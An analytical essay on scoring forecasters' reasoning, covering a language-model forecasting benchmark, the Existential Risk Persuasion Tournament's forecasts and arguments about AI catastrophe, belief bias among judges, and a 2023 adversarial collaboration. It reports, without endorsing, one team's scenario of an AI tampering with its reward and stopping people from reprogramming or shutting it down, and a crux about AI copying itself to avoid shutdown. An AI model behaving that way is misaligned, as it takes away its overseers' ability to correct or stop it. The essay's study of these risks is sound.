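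A backtest on such questions would therefore favour whatever kind of reasoning leads to low estimates. Even a good record may help little with the longest questions. In the same participants' forecasts for 2097, specialists put the chance of nuclear use within 100 years at 40% and the others put it at 42%, so knowing which group had forecast better until 2022 hardly changes the estimate.

### Replaying recent questions

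Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using recent questions and hiding the outcomes. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that does this for language models. The test has 345 resolved questions, 97 from a prediction market and 248 from news stories. Each model receives a question and a simulated date, usually halfway between the question's opening and its resolution. The model can search a fixed collection of articles, but software blocks any published on or after that date.

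The main comparison used six models and 120 of the questions. The researchers excluded any question that had opened before a model's training data ended, since the model might have known the answer. This left 525 forecasts. Models that answered from memory were correct 58.7% of the time, and models that could search the articles were correct 68.8% of the time. Models that could search but also had to build a causal graph, a diagram of dated events and the links between them, were correct 64.4% of the time. Making the models set out a causal argument therefore did not improve their forecasts and may have made them slightly worse.

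Chi and colleagues score the reasoning by comparing it with what happened later. After a question resolves, a second set of software agents collects evidence about the outcome, builds a reference graph and estimates how much each event mattered. The score is the share of the five most important events that the forecasting model had included in its own graph and dated to within seven days of the correct date.

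When the models could search, correct forecasts contained an average of 0.54 of the five events (10.8%), and incorrect ones contained 0.40 (8.0%). If all the forecasts and events were independent, this gap would be a little over two standard errors. But the 525 forecasts come from only 120 questions, so the real uncertainty is larger and the gap could be due to chance. Without search, the gap almost disappeared, at 5.1% against 4.7%.

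The sources differed more between correct and incorrect forecasts. In the version with search and a graph, 62.6% of the sources behind correct forecasts also appeared in the reference evidence, compared with 48.0% for incorrect ones. With search alone, the gap was about two percentage points.

Human annotators checked 492 of the events in the reference graphs and accepted 68.3%. They rejected 23.0% because the event was invented, had the wrong date or did not match its source, and left the rest undecided. A forecasting model could therefore lose marks for failing to predict an event that never happened.

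More importantly, nobody can calculate this score until the outcome is known, so it cannot replace accuracy on questions that never resolve. Forecasters also get no credit for identifying a danger that people then prevented, because the reference graph describes only what happened.

It may be most useful for validating other scores. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both gave North Korea an 18% chance of having nuclear weapons by 2007. One thought the state had a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of building a bomb if it did. The other thought it had a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of building a bomb if it did. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, so both would have had a Brier score of 0.67. But the second forecaster was right about the state's survival, and a score based on events could reflect that.

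Researchers could test the EQMs the same way, by checking whether high-scoring rationales mention more of the events that later turned out to matter. Each question would then provide several observations instead of one, so the test might need fewer questions. It would still provide little evidence about forecasts that span decades, because half of the WorldReasoner questions ran for 86 days or less.

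### Raters without hindsight

Software that hides articles from a language model cannot remove what the model learned in training. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, answered 69.2% of the 120 questions correctly from memory. When Chi and colleagues kept only questions that opened after the model's training data ended in August 2025, the figure fell to 52.7%. The later questions may have been harder, but the researchers attribute the drop to memorised facts.

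The same knowledge could affect a model that rates rationales. The Team Dynamics test avoids this by using recent questions, but a model trained on modern text has learned what happened to India, Pakistan and North Korea after 1988.

One way to avoid this problem is to train a language model only on text from before the forecasts. A model trained on text up to 1987 could score a rationale from 1988 without having seen the outcome. It would also assess the premises against what people knew at the time, as a fair reader should.

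Such a rater would have to pass two checks. The first is for leaks of modern knowledge, which can come from misdated documents in archives, modern introductions in new editions of old books, or the examples developers use to teach a model to follow instructions. Researchers could look for leaks by asking the model to predict events after its cut-off date and seeing whether it does suspiciously well.

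The other check is whether the historical model can mark rationales at all. There is far less text from before 1988 than modern models learn from, so the model might interpret rationales poorly. Even GPT-4o gave implausible marks when it checked the EQM patterns one at a time. Researchers should therefore try the historical model on the ACE rationales before using it on older ones. If its scores did not correlate with accuracy there, a failure on forecasts from 1988 would not be evidence about long horizons.

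Researchers could also use human raters if the questions were obscure enough. Few people know, for example, whether the border between Ethiopia and Somalia changed between 1997 and 2022. After scoring each rationale, raters could say what they thought had happened and how sure they were, and researchers could exclude anyone who remembered the outcome. Removing country names would keep raters from recognizing better-known cases, but they couldn't then check the facts in the rationale or notice important ones that the forecaster had left out.

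## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its rationales

Old forecasts have known outcomes but rarely come with reasons. Participants in the XPT wrote millions of words of argument, much of it about human extinction, but most of the tournament's questions are still open. The XPT is useful for studying how people explain a forecast of AI catastrophe, and whether a reasoning score could help anyone choose between the two camps.

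### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. In one of the Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of the results, Bridget Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. In the summary on AI, Rose Hadshar reverses the numbers, but this must be a slip, since her own table has forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI. The rest worked on biological risks (12), nuclear weapons (12), climate (9) or long-run risks in general (15). The organisers recruited them through research organisations, universities and companies, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. The organisers did not claim that the experts were typical of their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in the effective altruism movement.

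The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, and the organisers encouraged them to write rationales. They then joined teams to discuss and revise their forecasts, but experts and superforecasters argued with each other only in the later stages. Each team combined its members' rationales into a shared wiki. The organisers asked teams to include the strongest argument for their median forecast, the case for any lower or higher forecasts they found plausible, and the main points of disagreement and doubt.

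The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasion. For dates up to 2030, they can check forecasts against outcomes. For later dates, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other experts and superforecasters will say. They also gave prizes for good rationales, hoping to encourage explanations that would make other people's forecasts more accurate. On a question about 2100, the organisers can see that a rationale changed readers' forecasts, but not whether it made them more accurate.

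### What the two groups forecast

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Hadshar reports these medians:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
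| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Most of the gap in the extinction forecasts for 2100 comes from disagreement about whether there will be a catastrophe at all. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough chance that a catastrophe, if it happened, would lead to extinction:

superforecasters: 0.38 / 2.13 = 18%

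AI experts: 3 / 12 = 25%

These are ratios of medians, so they may not match what any one forecaster believed. The two groups' ratios are fairly close, since the experts' is only 1.4 times the superforecasters', while the experts' forecast of a catastrophe is 5.6 times as high.

Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only a little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and six times with it. These numbers are rough, because only about 20 AI experts answered and the survey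 did not define extinction in detail. But they suggest the two groups mainly disagree about what would happen once such AI existed.

The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. A funder deciding where the next grant should go may therefore not need to decide whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate. The choice of estimate matters more for large budgets. When participants divided $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters ended up giving more to nuclear weapons than to AI.

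The way organisers ask for small probabilities can also change the answers. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who gave odds instead of percentages put the risk of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower. The tournament's own participants were probably harder to sway, since they had more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the subject. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events and that the tournament's numbers may be too high or too low. This is a serious problem for reasoning scores, because two people could reason identically and still give very different numbers if the question were worded differently, and scoring their reasoning would not reveal the effect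 of the wording.

### The case for low and high estimates

Hadshar sorts the arguments in the wikis by the point in dispute and quotes from nine teams. These are the main ones:

| Point in dispute | For a low estimate | For a high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether advanced AI will arrive in time | Current methods may not be enough, and past predictions of human-level AI came too early | Progress has been fast, often faster than experts predicted, and larger models may keep improving |
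| Whether it will arrive suddenly | (none listed) | AI may improve itself in a rapid loop |
| Whether its goals will conflict with ours | Safety research is growing, and AI may help with it | Safety research is falling behind, and developers may get only a few attempts |
| Whether it will have a reason to harm people | AI need not have ill intent, and could find more resources in space | AI may act to prevent its own shutdown, or use up resources that people need |
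| Whether it will be able to | Killing nearly everyone is very hard, and people will defend themselves | AI could use pathogens, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains or technologies that nobody has thought of |
| Whether people will give it control | People will see the danger, and governments will regulate | Giving AI control will be more efficient, and regulation may fail |

Seven of the nine teams argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard. One pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about 10,000 belong to tribes that don't need the outside world. Another thought an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons.

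Forecasters with high estimates had a good reply, which was that an AI would not need to hunt anyone. It might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, or cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. The difficulty of finding people in remote places is a strong argument against deliberate extermination, but it doesn't apply if the whole planet becomes uninhabitable.

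It is also mostly an argument about how a catastrophe would lead to extinction, the step on which the two groups' medians differ least. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, and AI experts put it at 12%. To explain that gap, a rationale would have to show why AI would or would not kill at least a tenth of humanity.

One team came closer to this with an argument about shutdown. The team supposed that an AI would find it easier to tamper with the source of its reward than to earn the reward as its designers intended. People who noticed would want to reprogram the AI or switch it off. The AI would foresee this and could protect its reward only by stopping them, which would probably be catastrophic. Each step is open to challenge, but a reader can at least see where to object. A sceptic could doubt, for example, that an AI would care about its future reward at all, or that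 it would be strong enough to resist.

### The form of the arguments

Hadshar's quotations are a selection, and Williams warns that the arguments in the wikis neither fully describe what forecasters thought nor represent a consensus. Even so, the quoted passages have some common weaknesses a judge of reasoning would notice.

They contain many causal steps but rarely attach a probability to any of them. For comparison, Hadshar cites an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith of the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. He puts the chance that it will be feasible to build suitably advanced systems at 65%. He then gives 80% to strong incentives to build and deploy them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and 65% to some of the deployed systems seeking power in ways that cause, say, over a trillion dollars of damage. Each probability assumes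 the steps before it, so the chance of all four is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 13.5%

Carlsmith estimates a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction. Someone who halved each of these four probabilities and changed nothing else would get 5% / 16, or about 0.3%, close to the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100. Several modest disagreements could therefore produce a gap even larger than the one between the groups. The quoted rationales don't include enough numbers to show whether this happened.

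Base rates are just as hard to check. One team called extinction very unlikely on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", but the quoted passage does not name the past cases behind that rate. Several teams used the history of AI predictions as a reference class and drew opposite conclusions. Some noted that forecasts of human-level AI had repeatedly come too early, and others that recent systems had beaten expert predictions. Both claims can be true, since people may be too optimistic about distant breakthroughs and too pessimistic about the next few years. A good rationale would explain which record is more relevant to 2100.

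Forecasters on both sides also appealed to authority. One team cited the many experts who think current methods will not lead to AGI, and another wrote that most experts expect AGI within one to three decades. Some forecasters wanted to give little weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, because they considered him overconfident and thought his past predictions had been wrong. Deferring to specialists on a technical question is reasonable, but when they disagree, a forecaster still has to choose whom to believe, and the rationale should explain that choice.

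Some low estimates depended on the wording of the question. If an AI killed 99.99% of a population of eight billion, 800,000 people would survive, and the extinction question would resolve as "no". One team wrote that "5000 is an incredibly small number of people". A judge should give credit for this careful reading of the criteria. But officials who see only the 0.38% could easily conclude that civilisation is safe, when the forecast is only about whether more than a few thousand people survive.

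At the other extreme, one team imagined a self-improving military computer virus that passes a simulated test of starting a nuclear war, then decides to prove itself by starting a real one. It strikes on 1 May, using the parades for International Workers' Day as cover. Each detail makes the story more vivid but less probable, which is another reason not to reward detail for its own sake.

Nobody appears to have scored the quality of these rationales systematically. In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed measuring the insightfulness of explanations, among other things, in such tournaments. Someone must also have decided which rationales deserved prizes. But the institute's summaries sort the arguments by content without scoring their quality, and Karvetski and colleagues tested the EQMs on two other datasets.

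The wikis would be a poor choice for such a test. Each one had to argue for low, middling and high forecasts, so its score could not be matched to a single probability. Because the organisers asked for opposing arguments, nearly every team would get some credit for considering them, whether or not its members had taken them seriously. One team listed the idea of an AI that cools the planet among its arguments for a *lower* forecast, a mistake Hadshar corrects. The rationales that participants wrote individually would be more useful, because each comes with one person's forecast.

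Specialists and generalists may simply write differently, so the most useful comparison would be within each group, for instance between the estimates of the AI experts with the best rationales and those of other AI experts.

### Why four months of argument changed so few minds

*The Extinction Tournament* describes the original hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would together produce good forecasts that both groups could agree on. That did not happen, and according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), even the most active participants mostly kept their views.

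Reasonable people can fail to persuade each other if they already know each other's arguments. Moving from 0.38% to 3% means multiplying the odds by

(0.03 / 0.97) / (0.0038 / 0.9962) = 8.1

To reach the experts' 3%, a superforecaster would therefore need evidence that is about eight times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it is not. Hearing a familiar argument again provides no such evidence. But the other group's forecast is also evidence. A superforecaster who learned that informed people had considered the same arguments and still said 3% should probably have raised their forecast at least a little, and an expert who learned that skilled forecasters said 0.38% should probably have lowered theirs.

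In the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the lack of movement. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, instead of weighing the evidence as Bayes' theorem requires, and may have done so more freely on distant questions because they faced less risk of an embarrassing score. They cite two findings in support. People strongly concerned about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

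The pattern of extreme long-range forecasts is weak evidence of bias. Anyone who thinks dangerous AI is still decades away should give a low probability for 2030 and a high one for 2100, however carefully they reason. A different measure of extremity could also easily reverse such a pattern. Between 2030 and 2100, the difference between the median extinction forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points, but the ratio shrinks from 200 to 8. Those medians cover all the AI experts, not only the most concerned participants, so they do not contradict the finding.

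Their misjudgement of other people's forecasts is better evidence. They had months to learn what others thought, and reciprocal scoring gave them a reason to predict it accurately. Overestimating how much others agree with you is a common mistake, and it fits the idea that they paid too little attention to opposing arguments. But people can misjudge what others believe and still be right about AI. The finding also concerns only one side of the debate. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts either, and they may have been just as keen to confirm what they already thought.

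Some participants blame the format. Experts and superforecasters had been working for months by the time they debated each other. Many were tired, and unlike in the first team stage, they didn't have to post. One participant doubted that people could settle such complicated disagreements in comment threads and wished for live calls. Another said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, that it was barely better than ordinary internet argument, and that one member believed humanity could not die out unless God decided it. This participant also believed the organisers had mistakenly counted them as a superforecaster.

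These are anecdotes from a few people, each of whom saw only a small part of the tournament. But there are other signs that many superforecasters had little contact with AI specialists. The tournament started with only 32 AI experts. According to one reader of the full report, 51% of all experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One team's wiki refers to "the team's AI expert" in the singular.

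Low engagement cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the most active participants also rarely changed their minds, and the disagreement persisted in a smaller 2023 project designed for closer discussion. The complaints matter more for scoring the rationales, because a low score for a weak argument in a wiki would not distinguish between the best its side could offer and what one tired volunteer typed in the fourth month.

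### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares the accuracy of the superforecaster and expert groups. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

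Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

These rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Their success is therefore no reason to put the risk of extinction by 2100 at zero, which is what the no-change rule implies.

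Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, but the experts were less surprised. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
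| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four results are far from independent, since rapid improvement in language models probably explains them all. Multiplying their ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, would overstate the evidence. If the results count as one piece of evidence, a typical ratio is a little under 3 to 1. Someone who began with equal confidence in both groups would then be about 74% confident in the experts, but only on the speed of AI progress.

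Climate technology, unlike AI, progressed more slowly than both groups had forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. A sceptic could therefore see the 3% forecast as another case of specialists expecting too much change in their own field, though a supporter could reply that the specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI.

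Both arguments are weak, because extinction depends on much more than the speed of progress. In the survey, even assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070, superforecasters gave extinction a median probability of 1%, compared with the experts' 6%. A superforecaster could admit to having badly misjudged the olympiad and still think that people would control the resulting systems, while an expert who forecast the olympiad well could be wrong about the danger.

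The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants had different views on long-term risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If all 169 participants were in the analysis, a measured correlation of zero would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.15 either way. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which pushes correlations towards zero. A modest relationship could therefore exist, but a government can't yet choose between the camps based on their members' accuracy.

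The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. The institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk.

Researchers could test a reasoning score before then by applying the EQMs to whatever rationales participants wrote on the 38 resolved questions, some of which ran for nearly three years, much longer than most questions in the ACE tournament. If all 169 participants had written enough to score, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a forecaster-level correlation of about 0.21. The correlation in the Team Dynamics data was 0.46, so the test could detect the relationship even if it were only half as strong over the longer period. But because everyone answered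 the same few questions, a rubric that happened to favour people who were optimistic about AI and pessimistic about hydrogen would look better than it was.

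## How judges' prior beliefs affect their ratings of arguments about AI catastrophe

Most people qualified to score the XPT rationales already have an opinion about whether AI could kill everyone. If they rate an argument higher because they accept its conclusion, the score partly reflects that opinion. Psychologists call this tendency belief bias, and have studied it mostly with arguments and studies whose quality the experimenters controlled. Nobody can control the quality of arguments about extinction as cleanly.

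### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked students whether conclusions followed from their premises. One argument's premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. The premises do not imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although everyone knows it is true.

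The table shows the percentage of students who accepted each kind of conclusion.

| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed logically. Before the third experiment, the researchers stressed that only logic counted, but the bias toward believable conclusions remained.

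It would also be hard to find unbiased judges by testing them on a few arguments. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, nine accepted the other. Of the 16 who rejected it, eight accepted the other. Whether a student judged one argument correctly therefore barely predicted whether they would judge the other correctly.

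Psychologists disagree about how belief affects reasoning. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, describes two accounts. In one, people check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion. In the other, they misunderstand logical necessity. Evans and colleagues had suggested something similar to the second account, that people may feel entitled to go by what they already believe when the premises neither prove nor contradict a conclusion. Nearly every argument about AI catastrophe is like this, since its premises can make extinction more or less likely but can't prove it or rule it out.

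Belief might also leave the reasoning intact and change only how readily people say "valid". In the third experiment, the gap in acceptance between valid and invalid arguments was 47 percentage points for unbelievable conclusions and about 23 for believable ones (24 from the rounded figures in the table). The smaller gap could reflect worse reasoning or just a lower threshold for saying "valid". Suppose arguments vary in how convincing they seem, with valid and invalid ones forming two bell curves of equal width, and a student says "valid" above some threshold. For unbelievable conclusions, students accepted 53% of valid arguments and 6% of invalid ones, which puts the curves 1.63 standard deviations apart. Lowering the threshold until students accept 91% of valid arguments, as they did for believable conclusions, would raise acceptance of invalid ones to 39%. The actual figure was 67%, so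 a lower threshold alone does not seem to explain the smaller gap.

The answer changes if the curves have different widths. If valid arguments vary about 1.6 times as much as invalid ones in how convincing they seem, a change of threshold reproduces all four percentages. This fit is weak evidence, because the model has four adjustable numbers and only four percentages to match. To settle the question, researchers would have to ask students how confident they were in each answer, which would show how acceptance changes across many thresholds.

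How an organiser should treat biased marks depends on how judges' beliefs affect them. If a judge's beliefs only change how strong an argument must be to get a good mark, the organiser can compare each rationale with others that the same judge marked and that reach the same conclusion. If judges stop checking arguments they agree with, their marks for those arguments contain less information, and adjusting the marks later can't recover it.

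### How experts and partisans rate evidence

A rationale about AI is closer to a research report than to a syllogism, because readers have to assess evidence as well as logic. In a famous experiment from 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed Stanford students two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it did not. They varied which research method went with which finding, so a preference for one method could not explain the results. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reproduce the original ratings and repeat the experiment with people online. These are the average ratings of how well the researchers had conducted each study, on a scale from −8 to 8:

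| Experiment | Judges | Study finding deterrence | Study finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 supporters of the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Original | 24 opponents | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Repeat | 50 supporters | 4.02 | 0.78 |
| Repeat | 68 opponents | −0.56 | 2.25 |

Lord, Ross and Lepper also concluded that mixed evidence drove the two sides further apart, but that claim has held up less well. Guess and Coppock point out that every student in the original experiment saw both studies, so there was no comparison group. When they randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, likewise found that polarisation does occur, but infrequently. People can evidently rate an unwelcome study poorly and still be slightly persuaded by it.

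Judges give low marks to arguments they disagree with partly because they scrutinize them more. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, looked harder for ways to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result. A judge who does this may feel thorough, and every fault they find may be real. The rating is still biased, because the same judge would have missed similar faults in an argument they agreed with.

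In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) measured how experts' prior beliefs affect their ratings of a study's methods. He sent a fictitious study to 75 reviewers for a behaviourist psychology journal. It tested whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their later interest in it, which behaviourists of the time firmly denied. Every reviewer read the same methods, but some read that rewarded children stayed the most interested and others that they became the least interested. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the methods 4.2 on average when the result agreed with the behaviourist view and 2.4 when it didn't.

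Mahoney had also unintentionally left a mistake in the manuscript, which said that the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three. Only 25% of reviewers who liked the result noticed the mistake, compared with 71% of those who disliked it. The 67 reviews were spread over five versions of the manuscript, so these percentages represent about three reviewers out of 12 and ten out of 14, and the true gap could be much smaller. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' views from their work for the journal instead of asking them.

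A general preference for positive findings could produce a similar pattern, but it probably does not explain Mahoney's result, because both of his versions reported a clear effect, in opposite directions. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers showed this preference, giving higher marks to the methods of a medical study when it reported an effect than when it reported no difference.

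*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) may be the closest parallel to the dispute over AI, because its subjects included working scientists from two opposed camps, parapsychologists and sceptics about extrasensory perception. According to Ersby (2013), in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists, of whom 38% replied, and 131 sceptics, of whom 30% replied. Each respondent rated an invented telepathy experiment, and the experiments varied in their results and the quality of their methods. Both camps gave higher ratings to experiments that supported their side. In Koehler's other study, of advanced science students, this effect was larger among those with stronger beliefs.

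The sceptics seemed somewhat more biased than the parapsychologists, though the difference could be due to chance (p < 0.10). Most scientists would say the sceptics are right about telepathy. So people can be right about a question and still rate arguments about it unfairly, which means that bias in one camp's ratings would not show that the camp is wrong.

### When doubting an implausible source is rational

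It can be perfectly sensible to trust a source less because of what it claims. Suppose a judge thinks a source is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable source asserts a claim only if the claim is true, and always does so then. An unreliable source asserts it half the time, true or not. If the judge gave the claim a probability p beforehand, then after the source asserts it,

probability that the source is reliable = 0.5p / (0.5p + 0.5 × 0.5) = p / (p + 0.5)

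For a judge who gave the claim 30%, this is 0.30 / 0.80, or about 38%. For one who gave it 1%, it is 0.01 / 0.51, or about 2%. Neither judge has made a mistake. The second judge's result is lower because that judge thought the claim was almost certainly false, and only an unreliable source would assert a false claim.

Both judges should also move towards the claim, whose new probability is

0.75p / (0.5p + 0.25)

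The first judge goes from 30% to 56% and the second from 1% to 2.9%. So the second judge should nearly triple the probability of the claim while losing almost all trust in the source. People in the death-penalty experiments responded in a similar way. They gave unwelcome evidence low marks but still shifted their beliefs towards it, so the low marks don't prove that they were irrational.

For the same reason, the marks are useless as an independent score. The two judges heard the same assertion, but one trusts the source 19 times as much as the other only because their prior beliefs differ. Suppose a government office asks the second judge to score a rationale that predicts catastrophe, gets a very low score, and lowers its estimate of the risk. The office has learned only that the judge thought catastrophe unlikely. If its estimate already included the judge's forecast, it has counted the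 same opinion twice.

The defence also applies only to what a judge cannot check. A reader of Mahoney's manuscript could not visit the playroom, so an implausible result was some reason to suspect the experiment. But eight children cannot form groups of three, whatever the experiment found, and an argument's validity does not depend on whether cigarettes are addictive. A judge might reasonably look harder for mistakes in a surprising paper, where they are more likely, but an organiser who wants to compare two rationales needs judges to look equally hard at both.

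### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

People may mark down each other's arguments about AI because they haven't understood them. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). It recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

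Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would most change their views about 2100. Most of these questions would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. This reduced the ratio between the medians from 250 to 167, but many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the two sides had not misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

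Near-term disagreements did not explain much either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points. The two sides also cared about different evidence. Concerned participants mostly chose questions about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the intended goals, while sceptics chose questions about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways.

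Most of the disagreement concerned what would happen after powerful AI arrived. Both sides thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

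These differences came from opposite starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the record of intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which sceptics generally thought were a poor guide to the future.

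This last difference would be a problem for a reasoning score even if every judge were fair. A concerned judge might give a careful six-step argument full marks, while a sceptical judge might mark it down on the grounds that arguments like that usually fail. Each would be applying their own standard of good reasoning, so telling them to ignore the conclusion would not bring their marks together.

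Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about where the two standards come from. One suspected the concerned participants of special pleading, if they trusted long arguments only about AI. Another thought they had little choice but to rely on such arguments, because sceptics can point to history, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Researchers could test the first reader's suspicion by asking both groups to rate long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they used old arguments about questions that have since resolved, they could also see which group's standard favoured the more accurate ones.

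### Rewarding essays that change the judges' minds

If a prize contest rewards essays for changing the judges' own probabilities, the judges' starting probabilities help decide which essays win, even though this rule might seem to avoid arguments about standards. Suppose an essay contains evidence that is twice as likely if AI will not cause a catastrophe as if it will. The evidence halves every judge's odds of catastrophe. A judge who started at 10% moves to 5.3%, a change of 4.7 percentage points, while a judge who started at 0.1% moves to 0.05%, a change of 0.05 points. If the prize depends on the change in percentage points, the essay scores nearly 100 times as high with the first judge.

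Measuring the change in judges' odds corrects the arithmetic, but their prior beliefs still affect which arguments win. An essay gets no credit for evidence the judges already know, and little for evidence they don't respect. If all the judges trust long theoretical arguments, entrants will learn to write them, and an essay built on historical precedent may lose to one that disputes a single step of an argument the judges already believe. The winning essay could be excellent, but its win mainly shows that it persuaded people like the judges.

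### Testing judges of AI arguments directly

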